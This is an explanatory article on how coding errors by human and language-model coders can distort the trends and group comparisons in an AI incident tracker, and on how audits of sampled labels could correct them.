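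The coders in the last two rows both get about 78% of their labels right, but the true shares are 69% and 31%. Readers therefore can't tell from an accuracy figure whether a published share is too high or too low. *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression* (2023) similarly warns that reporting a classifier's performance does little to keep its errors from biasing a study. It recommends using human labels to test for systematic errors and then correcting for them.

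When a label is rare, its published share limits how often coders can have applied it wrongly. The repository reports that 2% of incidents are pre-deployment. If specificity were 0.97, mislabelled post-deployment incidents alone would produce a share of about 3%, so specificity must be at least 0.98 for any coder who does better than chance. The published share doesn't limit sensitivity in the same way. If the model never mislabels a post-deployment incident but finds only one in five pre-deployment ones, a true share of 10% would still be published as 2%.

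### A trend without any change in the true share

Suppose that 40% of incidents are intentional every year and that specificity stays at 0.90, but that coders get better at recognising intent.

| Year | True share | Sensitivity | Published share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 40% | 0.70 | 34% |
| 2022 | 40% | 0.75 | 36% |
| 2023 | 40% | 0.80 | 38% |
| 2024 | 40% | 0.85 | 40% |
| 2025 | 40% | 0.90 | 42% |

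A chart would show the intentional share rising every year, as the tracker's does.

Sensitivity to intent could change between years even if one model coded every year with the same instructions. Suppose the model codes 95% of scams as intentional, but only 45% of cases where a company knew about a harm and carried on. If scams make up half of the intentional incidents in 2021 and nine tenths in 2025, and the company cases make up the rest, average sensitivity rises from 0.70 to 0.90 because more of the intentional incidents are easy to recognise.

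Constant error rates cannot create a trend, but they make real ones look smaller. With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, a true rise in a cause's share from 40% to 60% would appear as a rise from 40% to 55%.

The trend in the tracker is probably partly real. The repository reports that fraud, scams and targeted manipulation also grew as a share of incidents every year, and coders are unlikely to mistake many scams for accidents. But more scams would also raise average sensitivity, which could exaggerate the rise. If the true share went from 40% to 50% while sensitivity went from 0.70 to 0.90, the published share would go from 34% to 50%, a rise of 16 points instead of 10.

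### Comparing groups of incidents

Researchers also use the labels to compare groups, for example to ask whether incidents with image generators are more often intentional than incidents with chatbots. If the error rates are the same in both groups, the false labels partly cancel out:

observed difference = true difference × (Se + Sp − 1)

*Beyond survivorship bias* (2026), a paper on drug discovery, derives this result for a classifier that sorts molecules. If people coding incidents have a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90, the multiplier is 0.75. Suppose 80% of incidents in one group and 20% in the other were truly intentional. The published shares would be 70% and 25%, so the gap would shrink from 60 points to 45, but the first group would still have the larger share.

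In real data, error rates are seldom the same in every group. In Miller and colleagues' data, reviewers judged that 24% of white patients' gunshot wounds and 5% of Black patients' were accidents, a gap of 18 points. Under the hospital codes, the figures were 39% and 32%, a gap of 7 points. If the error rates had been the same for both groups, the gap would have been about 11 points.

The mix of injuries can explain the rest. Hospital coders recorded 28% of assaults as accidents but 7% of self-harm cases. Assaults made up 91% of Black patients' non-accidental injuries and 64% of white patients'. If coders made errors at their overall rate for each kind of injury in both groups, they would give accident codes to about 29% of Black patients' non-accidental injuries and 24% of white patients'. That is enough to produce the published figures, even if coders never treated similar cases differently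 because of race.

Error rates that differ by type of incident can also create a difference where none exists. Suppose 40% of harms from both image generators and recommender systems are intentional. Coders recognise intent in 90% of the intentional image cases but only 50% of the intentional recommender cases, where the evidence is mostly in internal documents. If they also code 10% of unintentional harms as intentional (a specificity of 0.90), the published shares are 42% and 26%. Because coders lacked the internal documents, a regulator might wrongly conclude that recommender companies rarely foresee the harm they do.

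Coding errors can also distort comparisons between two labels. Mylius designed the tracker's tool to assign the risk domain and all three causal labels in a single request, so a model that misreads an accident as a scam may choose "malicious actors", "human" and "intentional" together. Part of the association between these labels could come from the model tending to give consistent answers.

### Which uses can tolerate the errors

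Someone looking for examples can tolerate many coding errors. A researcher who wants cases of pre-deployment failure can read the incidents with that label and discard the wrong ones in an afternoon. Cases the coders missed are a bigger problem, so the researcher shouldn't treat the list as complete.

Large contrasts are also fairly safe from coding errors. If a published share rose from 20% to 60% while specificity stayed at 0.90, the true share could have been constant only if sensitivity had risen by at least 40 percentage points, from 28% or less. Booth reported that incidents in which malicious actors used AI had increased eightfold since 2022. Coding errors are unlikely to explain much of that increase, because even if coders had gone from finding half of these cases to finding all of them, the number found would only have doubled.

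Small yearly changes in published shares are much less reliable than large ones. If 40% of incidents are intentional, a five-point change in coders' sensitivity moves the published share by two points. An analyst who sees the share rise from 48% to 50% can't tell whether intentional incidents became more common or the coding changed.

The labels are least suitable for assigning responsibility in a single case. *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals* gives the formula for positive predictive value, the probability that such a label is correct:

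probability = Se × p / (Se × p + (1 − Sp) × (1 − p))

If 53% of incidents were truly intentional, a coder with a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.90 for that category would be wrong in about 9% of the cases they labeled "intentional". If 2% of incidents were truly pre-deployment, a coder with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.99 for that category would be wrong in about 45% of the cases they labeled "pre-deployment".

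These are averages, and the cases that people argue over are usually harder than average. Amazon's experimental hiring tool, which ranked women lower, is an example. Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, found that some news reports blamed sexist input data, while others wrongly described the algorithm as better than human judgment. As in the Kenwood case, the label would depend on which reports the coder believed. Sidhu and colleagues treat finding the causes of one incident and finding patterns across many as separate kinds of analysis. A court or regulator deciding who was at fault needs an analysis of the single incident, which a label from the tracker can't replace.

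### Selective reporting and growth in AI use

Published shares can change even if every label is correct, because editors and journalists choose which incidents enter the database. Atherton added 148 incidents between May and July 2026. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, where reports of manipulated media around an election led him to search the local press and work backwards. He warns against treating such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. The Kosovo cases are nearly all fabricated videos and images, and presumably intentional. If 60% of the 148 incidents were intentional, the share without the Kosovo cases would be about 55%.

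Shares for past years can also change when incidents are added later. Earlier in 2026, Atherton searched news and fact-checking services in the Balkans and added deepfake scams from 2023 and 2024 that the database had missed. These additions raise the intentional share for those years if the proportion of intentional cases is higher among them than among the existing entries. A reader who compared two versions of the chart might blame the coders for a difference that came from the added incidents.

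News coverage is also uneven. Ledford found that, in the OECD's monitor, incidents affecting workers were concentrated in arts and entertainment, and thought news coverage likely overrepresents some industries. The total amount of coverage also changes from year to year. The OECD notes that AI incidents seem to be getting more media attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

A third influence is how much people use AI. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that chatbots encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million conversations with US users who sought support in 2024, and in 4 million in 2025. Over the same period, conversations in which users sought support tripled from about 4 million to 12 million, so the share with these failures fell from 60% to about 33%. These are rough estimates that extend OpenAI's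 figures to other companies' chatbots, but they show how total harm can increase while each use becomes safer.

The paper could not make the same calculation for deepfake scams, because attackers don't report their attempts, and failed scams rarely become public. Scams are a large part of the rise in intentional incidents, so it is unclear whether AI tools are becoming more harmful per use or more people are using them to commit fraud.

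Shares can also mislead because they must add up to 100%, so a category's share can fall even as its number of incidents rises. According to the repository, failures from a lack of capability or robustness made up a shrinking share of incidents between 2021 and 2025. If the total grew from 100 to 225 incidents and their share fell from 40% to 25%, the number of these failures would still have risen from 40 to about 56.

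### Auditing a sample of the labels

To find the missing error rates, researchers could draw a random sample of incidents, have people establish the right labels, and compare these with the tracker's. An audit of 300 incidents might give these invented results:

| Right label | Tracker: intentional | Tracker: unintentional | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intentional | 136 | 24 | 160 |
| Unintentional | 14 | 126 | 140 |
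| Total | 150 | 150 | 300 |

Sensitivity is 136 / 160, or 0.85, and specificity is 126 / 140, or 0.90. The correction changes a published share of 50% to 53%. Edwards and colleagues give a formula for the uncertainty in the corrected share, which includes the uncertainty in the error rates. For a database of 1,600 incidents, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 59%.

That is no better than using the audit alone, in which 160 of 300 incidents (53%) were intentional. The error rates are more useful for smaller groups, such as a single year or industry, where the audit contains too few incidents to estimate the share directly. But researchers can apply the overall error rates to these groups only if the tracker's error rates are the same in every group.

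*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) also assumes constant error rates. Its researchers measured a language model's error rates on 164 pairs of items from reviews of scientific papers, which people had labelled as similar or not. They used those rates to correct the model's labels for 65,704 pairs, and acknowledged that this assumes the rates are the same across all of them.

This assumption is the one most in doubt for the tracker's trends, so an audit would need to sample early and recent years separately. Samples of 100 incidents from 2021 and 100 from 2025 would only just be enough to detect a rise in sensitivity from 0.70 to 0.90. If 40 incidents in each sample were intentional, the 95% interval for that increase would run from about 3 to 37 percentage points.

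Rare labels need even larger audits. In Edwards and colleagues' example, 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive for HIV, and the correction lowered the estimate to 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the study that supplied the test's specificity included only 32 uninfected people. An audit of 300 AI incidents would include many more than 32 post-deployment cases. But the published pre-deployment share is only 2%, and each post-deployment case that the tracker mislabelled would still change the estimated share by about a third of a percentage point or more.

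The most relevant precedent is *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)*, a study of AI security weaknesses. A reviewer judged each of 1,200 incidents before seeing the models' answers for it. The share of correct labels ranged from 93% for two categories, including prompt injection, to 13% for weaknesses in the databases that some AI systems search. The study used these results to correct the count for each category. However, every direct check of a label involved reports from software security databases. None of the 342 incidents from news coverage were checked this way, so the study had to assume a wide range of possible error rates for them. The AI Incident Database consists mostly of news coverage, so the tracker can't use this study's error rates.

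The study also found that a correction can adjust a category that coders use too rarely but can't recover one that they never use. The classifier behind the study's ranking never marked an incident as out of scope, although about 38% of the 1,200 incidents were. The tracker's model does sometimes choose "other", but a correction would be extremely uncertain because the published counts include only 8 to 12 such incidents per label.

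The corrected share also depends on how the auditors decide which labels are right. If they read only the articles the model read, the corrected share estimates how many incidents in the whole database they would have labeled intentional, which may differ from how many actually were.

The pilot study of ten incidents is far too small to support these corrections. Suppose five of the ten were intentional and a model labelled all ten correctly. The 95% intervals for its sensitivity and specificity would each still run from 57% to 100%. Within those ranges, a published share of 50% could correspond to a true share anywhere from 12% to 88%. If the MIT AI Risk Initiative chooses the incidents for its planned larger study at random and publishes a table like the one above for each causal label and period, other researchers will be able to correct the tracker's shares.
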